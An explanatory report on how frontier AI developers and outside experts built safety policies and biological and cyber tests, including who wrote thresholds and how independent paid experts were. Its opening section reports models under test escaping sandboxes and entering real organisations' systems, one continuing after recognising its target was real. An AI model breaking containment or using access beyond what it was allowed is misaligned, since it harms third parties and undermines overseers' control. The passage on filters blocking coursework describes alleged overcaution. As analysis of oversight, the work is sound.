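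### When models attacked real systems

In 2026 models under test went beyond their practice systems in exercises run by a developer, a contractor and a government institute.

| Who ran the test | Whose models | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models broke out of an isolated environment | They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |
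| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | Open by mistake | They entered the systems of several real organisations |
| UK AISI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Open on purpose | They misused outside accounts and services, with no known harm |

Anthropic found its cases in July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six runs had led to unauthorised access at three organisations, the earliest in April. OpenAI (2026) reported a case at Irregular a few days later. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another company with a case. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

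Irregular and Anthropic split responsibility for the tests in a way that hid the danger. Irregular built the practice environments and, in one of them, gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, and wrote instructions telling Claude that it had no internet access. The environments were in fact online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that either could have caught the error by checking the connections or reading the logs more carefully.

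Such an error was hard to spot in this kind of work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model, runs at least thousands of simulations, and saw problems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced ones. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Ordinary security software is little help because it flags every attack, including those the model is supposed to carry out.

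Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. It is unclear how many of the environments were faulty.

A contractor also can't correct how a model behaves once it has reached a real system, because only the developer can change that behaviour through training. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but in September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned and reckless.

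Keeping the tests in-house would not have fully solved the problem, since the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own testing. UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and told them which networks they could attack, but not what they could do online. Its monitoring picked up unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute then worked with GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove what the models had left there. At Irregular, the earliest of Anthropic's cases had gone unnoticed for about three months. Close monitoring seems to have mattered more than whether the tester was a company or a government.

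Because developers relied on the same supplier, Irregular's mistake affected models from four of them. Gryphon also worked for several developers, but a mistake in its questions could not have led to anyone's computers being broken into.

Irregular now plans to agree on each test's set-up with its customers and document it. OpenAI is reviewing how it and its testers decide on internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test. Anthropic says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible because it decides which safeguards to switch off. For now, Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. That makes its tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

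## Which parts of the developers' written safety rules came from outside experts?

The developers wrote most of the rules themselves. They chose the hazards, worded the biological thresholds and kept the power to decide, while outside experts contributed mainly to threat models, tests and security. The staff of ARC Evals, who specialised in AI rather than weapons, had the clearest influence of any outsiders on the documents.

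GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes developers' written safety policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Whoever shaped the policies may therefore have influenced those laws too.

### A rule in five pieces

Someone writing a rule of this kind has to choose a hazard (in the school example, cheating in French), build a threat model (the hurried pupil with a chatbot), set a threshold (the score of 90), design a test (the hundred sentences), and decide what happens once a model reaches the threshold (the move to a supervised hall).

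Anthropic (2023) published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The table lists who supplied each part of these first versions, as far as the evidence shows. "Autonomy" means a model's ability to act on its own, for example by copying itself to other computers.

| Piece | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
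|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Anthropic, which picked biology before it approached Gryphon | OpenAI, whose staff had picked similar areas for the GPT-4 tests | Google DeepMind, after its own "preliminary analyses" |
| Threat model | Biology: promised from outside experts. Autonomy: Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals | Brief reasons for each risk level; no outside author credited | Google DeepMind's own analysis; no outside biologist credited |
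| Threshold | Biology: general wording, no outside author credited. Autonomy: half of a set of tasks, with advice from ARC Evals | OpenAI's own levels, which it calls speculative | Google DeepMind's own levels |
| Test | Biology: in development with outside experts. Autonomy: designed with advice from ARC Evals | Examples that closely match OpenAI's study with Gryphon | Not yet written |
| Decision | Anthropic | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Google DeepMind; no decision-maker named |

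Outside experts may have contributed to rules that do not credit them, because much of this work was confidential. Casagrande told senators that Gryphon's work for developers included "the development of biosecurity policies". He did not say which developers or which policies, so some of the uncredited wording may have come from his firm.

### ARC Evals and the design of the rules

ARC Evals and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the general design that Anthropic followed, called a "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them as its models grow, and pauses if its protections are not ready. In its own policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement, it called the group's expertise "instrumental" and said that ARC Evals' framework had inspired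 its approach.

The other two developers adopted a similar plan. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, finds OpenAI's framework structurally similar to an outline that ARC Evals published in September 2023, although OpenAI used new terms. Google DeepMind credits 41 people by name in its framework, without giving their employers, but thanks only one outside organisation, METR (formerly ARC Evals).

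Anthropic loosely based its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on US biosafety levels, the government standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Those standards are public, so Anthropic didn't need a consultant to use them. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while it was writing rules for models that nobody had built.

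ARC Evals advised Anthropic on its tests for autonomy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as adding a feature to an existing program, and planned to choose tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that already succeeded one time in ten. The rule was cautious, because a model with only a 10% chance of success on each try would pass three or more of the five tasks about 77% of the time.

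In October 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic dropped this threshold, which was the most exact one that outsiders had helped to write. In the change log to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it no longer thought such abilities called for stronger protections by themselves. It kept a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

### The hazards came first

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to focus on biology before they had results from experts. Anthropic approached a biosecurity firm, so it already suspected that biology was a risk, and OpenAI's staff had guessed at GPT-4's risks before they recruited testers. OpenAI said in a statement for the Bletchley Park summit that its new Preparedness team would track cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and models that copy themselves and adapt. Its December 2023 framework lists almost the same risks.

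The head of that team spoke at the same Senate forum as Casagrande. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) describes in-house staff who would test models and forecast risks, and an advisory body drawn from across the company. It mentions no outside biologists, although OpenAI was probably already working with Gryphon on the study it published eight weeks later. A missing credit is therefore weak evidence that outside experts weren't involved.

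Anthropic also decided that its policy would apply only to disasters causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This limited how much of the biologists' advice could end up in the rules, because Gryphon's workshops for Anthropic produced some scenarios that might never reach either figure, such as damage to the quality of life of an ethnic minority.

By October 2024 Anthropic was more open about its reasons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributes the choice of hazards to "commissioned research reports", talks with domain experts, expert forecasters, public research, other companies and internal discussion. The word "commissioned" suggests that Anthropic paid for some of this advice, but the company does not say which source had the most influence. Anthropic kept a formal threshold for CBRN weapons and moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities to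 keep under review.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework covered biology but left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though the company was already testing its models for all three.

### Who worked out how an attack might happen?

In September 2023 Anthropic had a method for building a biological threat model but had not finished one. It described the steps in an appendix on misuse. It would first describe who might attack, with what goal, method and target, and how likely and harmful the attack would be. It would then work out which new abilities in an AI model would raise that risk too far. Finally, it would find measurable signs that an AI model had those abilities, or would gain them as it grew.

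For biology, Anthropic promised to do this "in consultation with a number of world-class biosecurity experts", through a written report and a series of workshops. Less than three months later, Casagrande described workshops that Gryphon had held for Anthropic. These were probably the promised ones, though neither Anthropic nor Gryphon says so. If they were, experts under contract supplied the core of Anthropic's biological threat model, and Anthropic published the rule before finishing the analysis it depended on.

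Anthropic did not publish this analysis, but it admitted to disagreements "about every layer" of the work, including which threat models were right and how much added risk mattered.

OpenAI gave only a few sentences of reasoning for each of its four risk levels, from low to critical. For CBRN threats, it reasoned that a "medium" model might let people learn critical information faster than existing sources would. The outside testers of GPT-4 had reported much the same thing nine months earlier. OpenAI also wrote that such a model might provide supplier information, and Andrew White's chemistry test had involved finding a supplier. The testers' results therefore probably influenced the framework, although OpenAI does not cite them there.

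Google DeepMind wrote that amateurs cannot use many biological threats because they don't know which agents are harmful or how to acquire and misuse them. It did not mention laboratory skill, which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential and which OpenAI had called a more likely obstacle than information. A biosecurity specialist would probably have mentioned it. Google DeepMind may have covered laboratory skill in unpublished analysis, but the public version seems to have been written by people who think mainly about information.

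### Thresholds without numbers

The biological thresholds became more specific over the first year.

| Date | Developer | Whom would the model have to help? | To do what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Attackers in general, probably non-state groups first | Cause a catastrophe more easily than with search engines and textbooks |
| December 2023 | OpenAI ("high" risk) | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course | Create a CBRN threat |
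| | | An expert | Develop a new kind of threat |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A non-expert | Develop a known biological threat |
| | | Someone with a doctorate or more | Develop a new and severe one |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon, and use it |

All three developers ask whether a model would let people with little training do what now takes a specialist. They may have got this idea from the same experts, because Gryphon was preparing "Red Lines" for three leading developers by October 2023, two months before OpenAI published its levels. But the developers also read one another's policies, and Google DeepMind cites both earlier ones, so copying could explain the similarity just as well.

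None of these biological thresholds contains a number. OpenAI did suggest a numerical threshold for cybersecurity, which was a model that more than doubles a professional attacker's speed at key tasks. For biology, OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous. In its study with Gryphon, the researchers treated a score of eight out of ten as a sign of concern, although only a ten meant that a participant had completed the task. They also tried cut-offs of seven, nine and ten. Gryphon's experts could describe a good answer, but this did not establish how many good answers would make a model too dangerous to release.

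Setting a limit on the risk a model may add is only partly a question about biology. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. It would add an expected 0.1 successful attacks if ten people try over a decade, and ten if 1,000 people try. A virologist might be able to estimate the two percentages, but police and intelligence services know more about how many people would try. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that governments know things about attackers' plans that it doesn't. How much added risk is acceptable is a political question, on which a virologist has no more authority than anyone else.

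### Tests that match the experts' work

Gryphon's findings are easiest to see in how Anthropic rated its own models. Anthropic placed Claude 2 and its rivals at ASL-2. Its example of an ASL-2 model was one that can provide weapons information that a search engine can't, but too unreliably to be useful. This nearly summarises what Gryphon had found in Claude, and Anthropic cited the red teaming as grounds for the rating. The reasoning was somewhat circular, because the definition and the evidence seem to have come from the same exercise. Anthropic also had no controlled comparison with a search engine at that time.

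The red teaming seems to have shaped the rules for future models too. Before releasing a model at ASL-3, the next level, Anthropic would have world-class experts and engineers skilled at prompting try to extract dangerous information from it, spending at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject. Students and general biologists would not qualify as experts. The experts would consider how often the model gave dangerous help as well as how accurate it was. Gryphon's project had involved the same kind of specialists, who had to learn to prompt the model and asked each question repeatedly. But Anthropic did not require the experts to come from outside the company, so qualified staff could have done the work.

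OpenAI's framework includes a sample scorecard that matches a contractor's work even more closely. In one example, undergraduates and people with doctorates in biology write instructions using a search engine, with or without a model, and OpenAI compares their accuracy, completeness and innovation. The study with Gryphon, published six weeks later, had almost the same design and used the same three measures. Gryphon wrote the marking rubrics, so it may also have helped choose the measures. OpenAI called the scorecard purely illustrative and put an X where each result would go.

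### Security rules and final decisions

Outside experts had more influence on the rules against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, can remove its protections. Anthropic based its security commitments on a then-forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and others. Google DeepMind matched four of its five security levels to RAND's. RAND's scale has been the most lasting outside contribution to these rules, and Anthropic still used it in 2026 to describe the security that the most dangerous models would need.

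Outsiders had no vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model came close to a level for which the company had no protections. Its board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team would report to an internal advisory group, which would make recommendations to the chief executive, who could also decide without the group. The board could reverse the chief executive's decision. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put a model on hold or take further precautions, but did not say who would decide.

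Experts could still force a decision indirectly. If they extracted seriously dangerous information from an ASL-3 model, Anthropic's policy would forbid releasing the model. The company could then change the policy, but only publicly.

### What only the developers could supply

Without the developers, the experts would have had much less to test. Gryphon could compare Claude with earlier versions only because the developers helped it simulate those versions. In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI gave the experts an unrestricted research version of the model. By one automatic count, about 10% of the students' conversations with the ordinary version included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts' conversations with the research version. A second count, made with GPT-4, showed a smaller difference, with 28 such answers for the students and 17 for the experts. The research version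 also tended to give fuller answers, in one example listing 18 items where the ordinary version listed 10.

OpenAI's training material taught participants to ask models for step-by-step reasoning and evidence, and to watch for invented answers. This training mattered because most of the experts rarely used language models. OpenAI's automatic grader saved little work in a study of 100 people, but developers can use such tools to repeat a test on every new model.

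The schedule of tests also came from AI engineers. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning by the time a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger. Setting these figures took knowledge of how models improve, which a biologist would not have. The figures were also guesses, and in 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed safety margin because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it.

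Engineers could build a filter to block dangerous answers, but someone who knew about weapons had to say which answers were dangerous.

### Who builds the biological tests today

Outside specialists still write many of the biological tests. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a joint farewell post with his colleague Ben Mueller, Donoughe looks back on leading SecureBio's AI group. Mueller writes that the group began in response to demand from AI firms, and that all the leading developers and the major government AI agencies now work with it.

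| Test | Who built it | What it measures | How human experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, with support from the Frontier Model Forum | Solving problems in virology experiments | Claude has overtaken specialists in their own fields |
| World Class Biology | SecureBio | Very hard problems, often without a published answer | Under 15% |
| ABC-Bench | SecureBio | Carrying out technical steps in work with viral DNA | 24% on average, which leading models matched or beat |
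| ABLE | SecureBio | Using specialised biological AI tools | No figure given |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Deloitte, for Anthropic | Specialised knowledge of weapons | Recent Claude models beat them on about half |

Human specialists also mark some of the work, as they did in Anthropic's trials of written weapon plans.

SecureBio keeps one of its tests, ABLE, for independent assessments and does not share it under an open licence, whereas developers run ABC-Bench before releasing their models. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 to run tests without calling its experts back, but experts who keep control of a test stay involved in its use. Restricting access also keeps the questions out of the models' training data.

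Relying on a few suppliers is risky, as the failures at Irregular showed in cybersecurity. If SecureBio misjudges which biological skills matter, several developers and governments may make the same mistake. Mueller says that SecureBio draws on a large network of subject experts, which should help catch errors in individual questions. The network is less likely to correct a mistaken view of the threat if its members share that view.

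### From contractors to staff

Developers have also begun to employ specialists in biological and chemical weapons. Upstarts Media found OpenAI advertising for a research lead on chemical and biological risk, at a salary of at least $460,000 plus equity. That salary is more than twice the highest estimate of what OpenAI paid all the GPT-4 testers combined. Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity researcher more than a year earlier.

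OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* describes someone who designs new evaluations and is responsible for their scientific validity. Its advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists experience running programmes for outside researchers or expert reviewers as an advantage, so OpenAI's own specialists may spend part of their time choosing and supervising outside experts.

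It is unclear how many of these employees came from firms such as Gryphon, or when they moved, because developers publish no list of such hires. The documented moves are mostly in other directions. Heidy Khlaaf worked for OpenAI before joining Trail of Bits, and Donoughe is leaving SecureBio for RAND but remaining an adviser to SecureBio. Mueller praises the biologists and engineers in the group for turning down the chance to get rich at a biotech or AI firm. Casagrande co-authored OpenAI's study while he was still at Gryphon, so an expert could contribute to a developer's research without joining its staff.

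### A threshold based on scarce experts

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

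This is much more precise than the 2023 wording. It also sets a fixed baseline, because "otherwise" refers to a world with only the AI models of 2023. This avoids the problem with Reflection's trial of Beam, which compared a new model only with another recent one. Anthropic had recognized a version of this problem in its first policy, where it refused to accept a competitor's equally dangerous model as an excuse for its own.

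Someone still has to judge whether a model can replace a leading specialist, and other leading specialists are the obvious choice. SecureBio built World Class Biology to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare expertise. Donoughe warns that this approach will stop working once models outperform the best scientists, because no one will be able to write the correct answers. He suggests asking models to predict the results of experiments nobody has done, then running those experiments. This would work for predictions but not for new ideas or theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

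Donoughe also doubts that expert knowledge is as hard to write down as experts believe. His group has found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If he is right, developers and their models can learn much of what developers buy from specialists. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests some caution, because models that did well on written tests gave beginners little help with the full set of tasks.

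Under the current policy, Anthropic does most of the assessment itself. Its subject experts study the risks and draft a report, and the company says it will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic has also separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

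### Do the developers understand biology?

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog, an anonymous biologist doubts that Anthropic is competent to test AI models for dangerous biology. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis problems that Anthropic released publicly. One question asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another asked which sample contained a certain bacterium, but the sample marked as correct showed no sign of it. The biologist found several such errors within an hour, and argues that nobody should assume Anthropic's secret tests of dangerous biology are any better.

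The biologist's examples are specific, and damaging if they are right. The biologist admits that some may be mistaken, and relied on an AI model to dispute at least two of the official answers. But BioMysteryBench does not test knowledge of weapons, and outsiders wrote many of the tests that do. The post ridicules the use of a multiple-choice virology test with images to measure risk, and that description fits SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Mistakes in Anthropic's own benchmark are weak evidence about a test that virologists at another organisation wrote and checked. Mechanize, which sponsored the post, sells training tasks and tests to AI developers, and the biologist quotes its essays with approval.

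The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic used its biological tests to justify filters on its Fable 5 model that, according to the post, blocked undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health. Scientists who lose access to a useful tool can't inspect the tests' questions, answers or marking. There are good reasons not to publish these, but outsiders must then trust Anthropic and its suppliers. The biologist concedes that the tests "could be perfectly fine".

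### Bought, shared or in-house?

The developers' published thresholds contain very little biology. A policy analyst with no laboratory experience could have written that a model must not help an amateur make a weapon. Most of the specialised knowledge went into questions, marking rubrics and attack scenarios, which the developers and their contractors kept private. Still, the developers may have paid outside experts for their knowledge of weapons and put it into their own words, and Anthropic's description of ASL-2 and OpenAI's sample scorecard both fit that reading.

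The rules can also be read as the joint work of developers and outside experts. This reading fits Anthropic's first policy best, since ARC Evals advised on the design and the autonomy tests, RAND and Pattern Labs on security, and biosecurity experts on the threat models. It also fits OpenAI's study, in which neither side could have done the other's part. It does not fit the final decisions, which the developers made alone.

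The developers may also have written the rules in-house and had outsiders check them, although SecureBio and Deloitte do more than check, because they write tests on which the developers' judgements depend. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework looks most like an in-house product, and the company had only promised to explore how to involve third parties. The other two developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, assigns expert recommendations to an internal group of company leaders, and OpenAI says it consults specialists "across and beyond" the company.

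The 2023 policies at Anthropic and, less certainly, OpenAI are best described as joint work between the developers and outside experts. The policies might have had a quite different structure without ARC Evals. The biosecurity experts may have had little effect on the wording, but Anthropic would have had little basis for placing Claude 2 at ASL-2 without them.

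## How independent were experts whom the developers paid?

There is no public evidence that a developer's money changed what an outside expert concluded. But confidentiality agreements and secrecy about hazards often kept other people from checking those conclusions. Experts could also depend on a developer for access and further work, or get the job because they already feared the risk. Unpaid experts could face all of these limits too.

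### What David Relman could not say

In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times that the chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack, including ideas he had not thought to ask about. The company added some protections after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

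Relman would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with it. He also asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other details because he feared they could inspire an attack. The case for withholding those details is much stronger than the case for withholding the name. Naming the company would not have revealed how to make a weapon, though it might have shown attackers which product to try. It would also have let customers and officials ask whether the protections had improved.

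Relman's confidentiality agreement did not stop him from describing his experience or criticising the protections in general terms. But no company had to answer him, and readers have only his word for what happened. Such agreements were not unusual. OpenAI told members of its Red Teaming Network to expect them, and it had removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 tests for discussing the model with outsiders.

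### Casagrande's freedom to speak

Anthropic let Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific speak much more freely. He briefed White House officials, testified to senators about how his firm had tested Claude, and told Semafor that the results worried him, while Anthropic declined to add to its published account. But he kept the test questions private and did not name his other developer clients.

This doesn't show that Anthropic was more open than Relman's client, which may have been Anthropic. Casagrande's message also suited Anthropic, because its chief executive was giving the Senate a similar warning. A harder test of independence is whether an expert can say publicly that a client's protections are too weak.

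Kevin Esvelt of MIT has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, yet he gave The New York Times conversations in which their chatbots discussed dangerous biology. He argued that the industry should withhold far more of this information from ordinary users. Both companies disputed the danger. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text is very different from what an attacker would need to act. Because Esvelt named the products, readers could compare his claims with the companies' responses. He may have been free to name them because he used public versions of the chatbots, which a confidentiality agreement about an unreleased model might not cover.

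### Access and further work

An expert who needs a developer's permission to study a model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if unpaid. METR took no payment for its early evaluations, but it could not have done them without access to the models. A consulting firm also risks losing a customer.

Gryphon also worked for governments, so it depended less on AI companies than a firm with no other clients would. Its commercial interests did not all favour reassuring results. Clients buy more tests when the risk looks serious, so a biosecurity firm that finds nothing to worry about may lose future work. Gryphon's findings did not consistently lean one way. Its work on Claude produced alarming results, but the study it ran with OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4.

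No developer is known to have dropped a biosecurity expert over an unwelcome finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because a confidentiality agreement could keep such a case secret.

### Experts who were already worried

Esvelt had warned about synthetic biology for years before he tested chatbots, and The New York Times calls him "something of a Cassandra". Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned biosecurity scholars' objections. One of those scholars, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that virologists still can't reliably predict the effect of a new COVID-19 strain, despite intense study of the disease. Neither he nor Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stresses the need for laboratory experience, is among the experts known to have worked for developers.

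This evidence is circumstantial, because no developer has published a full list of the experts it hired or turned down. Developers also had a good reason to choose worried people, since someone who expects to find a problem will keep looking after a sceptic has stopped. But someone good at finding dangerous answers may be a poor judge of how much those answers matter.

Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science, so testing seems to have increased his concern. Study design can also limit the effect of an expert's expectations, as blind grading did in OpenAI's study with Gryphon.

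### Shared funders and shared footnotes

A broader criticism is that researchers and advocates took money from the same donors and cited one another until weak evidence looked strong. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) examined a policy paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk, looking for evidence that a model provides information people can't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what holds attackers back.

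None of the sources provided good evidence of this. Several relied on one experiment, in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. Two of its authors worked at SecureBio. The experiment had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots made the task easier. GovAI, a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, and the biosecurity project of a think tank called Helena all cited it anyway. A later study, which 1a3orn attributed to the same team, had the same flaw.

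The blogger 1a3orn noted that most of the organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely fund. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation may have sincerely wanted to know about the risk and paid for experiments that happened to be badly designed. Or it may have wanted research to cite in support of a ban it already favoured on open models. 1a3orn thought the truth might be somewhere in between.

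The criticism of the experiments was sound. Replying to the post, one of the later study's authors agreed that including a group using a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, but said the team was mainly worried about future models. Other readers pointed out that GovAI had not proposed banning existing models and had said in a footnote that it did not claim they were already too risky.

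The suspicion about Open Philanthropy's motives has less support. One reader had worked for 18 months at another organisation that the foundation funded, and could recall only one project that had come from the foundation. Open Philanthropy had also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued in a paper that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A foundation that wanted only alarming research would probably not have funded that institute, although Open Philanthropy may not have known about the paper in advance.

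### Who paid RAND and SecureBio?

Some of RAND's own staff had similar complaints. According to the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), they feared that Open Philanthropy's money had turned RAND into a vehicle for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose wealthy backers stress the existential risks of AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises Politico's reporting on RAND's part in the order. A RAND spokesperson replied that the organisation exists to research important topics and share the results.

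RAND had described its contribution to the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. But a critical letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website says that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The letter also accuses RAND of close ties to technology companies that benefit from the order.

Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million gift to RAND that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, assigned to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October 2023, which Matheny divided among technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

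It is unclear whether any of this money paid for RAND's exercise on biological attacks. RAND credited gifts from supporters and its own income without naming the donors. The October gift came after the teams had done their work that summer, but Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND in April.

Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny, RAND's president, helped oversee Anthropic in 2023 as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND did not name the two models it tested, so readers can't tell whether either was Anthropic's.

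| Recipient | Part in the debate | Support from Open Philanthropy | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET at Georgetown | Employed Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Washington Examiner |
| RAND | Ran the exercise on planning attacks | At least $24.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Published the paper on open models | At least $5 million by late 2023 | 1a3orn |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student experiment | At least $4 million by late 2023 | 1a3orn |
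| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the student experiment; builds tests for developers | About $1.4 million by late 2023 | 1a3orn |
| Helena | Cited the student experiment | About $500,000 | 1a3orn |

SecureBio also had support from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, for its virology test. Having several funders makes SecureBio less dependent on any one company, but those funders have included both worried donors and the AI industry.

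RAND's findings are the best reply to the suspicion about donors. Its supporters may have wanted alarming evidence, but RAND reported no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. The 2025 laboratory trial, which the developers' association helped to fund, also found no benefit on its main measure. Unlike the student experiment, both studies had a comparison group, so they could produce results their funders might not like.

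Even if nobody changes a result, donors can still influence a field by deciding which questions researchers have the money to study. The Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that some critics think this gives wealthy people's preferences more weight in policy debates.

### Why outsiders could not check the findings

An outsider would have needed the questions, Claude's answers, the marking rubric, and access to the same version of the model to check Gryphon's findings. Gryphon and Anthropic released none of these. 1a3orn wanted to know what Anthropic meant by a "small" effect, whether its experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet, and whether an attacker with textbooks or academic journals would have needed the model at all. Critics couldn't check whether textbooks contained the answers without knowing the questions.

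There was a good reason for this secrecy, since a list of the points where amateurs get stuck, with correct answers, would help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from criticising a badly designed test. In reply to 1a3orn, a SecureBio employee acknowledged that when a scientist misinterprets a secret example, outsiders cannot correct the mistake. 1a3orn responded that organisations that use secret evidence to argue for new laws should pay trusted critics to examine it.

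Publishing even part of the evidence lets outsiders question the findings. Gary Marcus could challenge OpenAI's statistics because the company had released its results, including the footnote he objected to. Nobody could make a similar argument about Gryphon's work on Claude, because there were no scores to analyse.

### Ways to check without publishing everything

RAND (2024) showed how much a biosecurity study can safely reveal. It published the plans' scores and its scoring method, so readers can repeat the main calculations. It also printed excerpts from four of the most troubling conversations, but edited the prompts so that nobody could copy the methods for getting past a model's refusals. Readers still can't see the plans, so they can't judge whether the scores were deserved.

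Another option is to show the hidden material to a few trusted people and publish their opinions. The New York Times did this informally when it shared its chatbot transcripts with seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins described some of the strategies for spreading infection as "remarkably creative and realistic". Google said its own biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, and found only harmless public information. The newspaper gave readers a view from outside the companies without printing the dangerous text. But it chose the reviewers itself, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed.

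Researchers can also use harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, as in the 2025 laboratory trial. They can then describe the tasks more openly, though critics may reasonably ask how closely the tasks resemble dangerous ones.

### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Anthropic's current policy sets out a written procedure for trusted reviewers. The procedure covers the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes about its models every three to six months. The company may remove passages from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It promises to acknowledge each cut and aims to give a brief reason.

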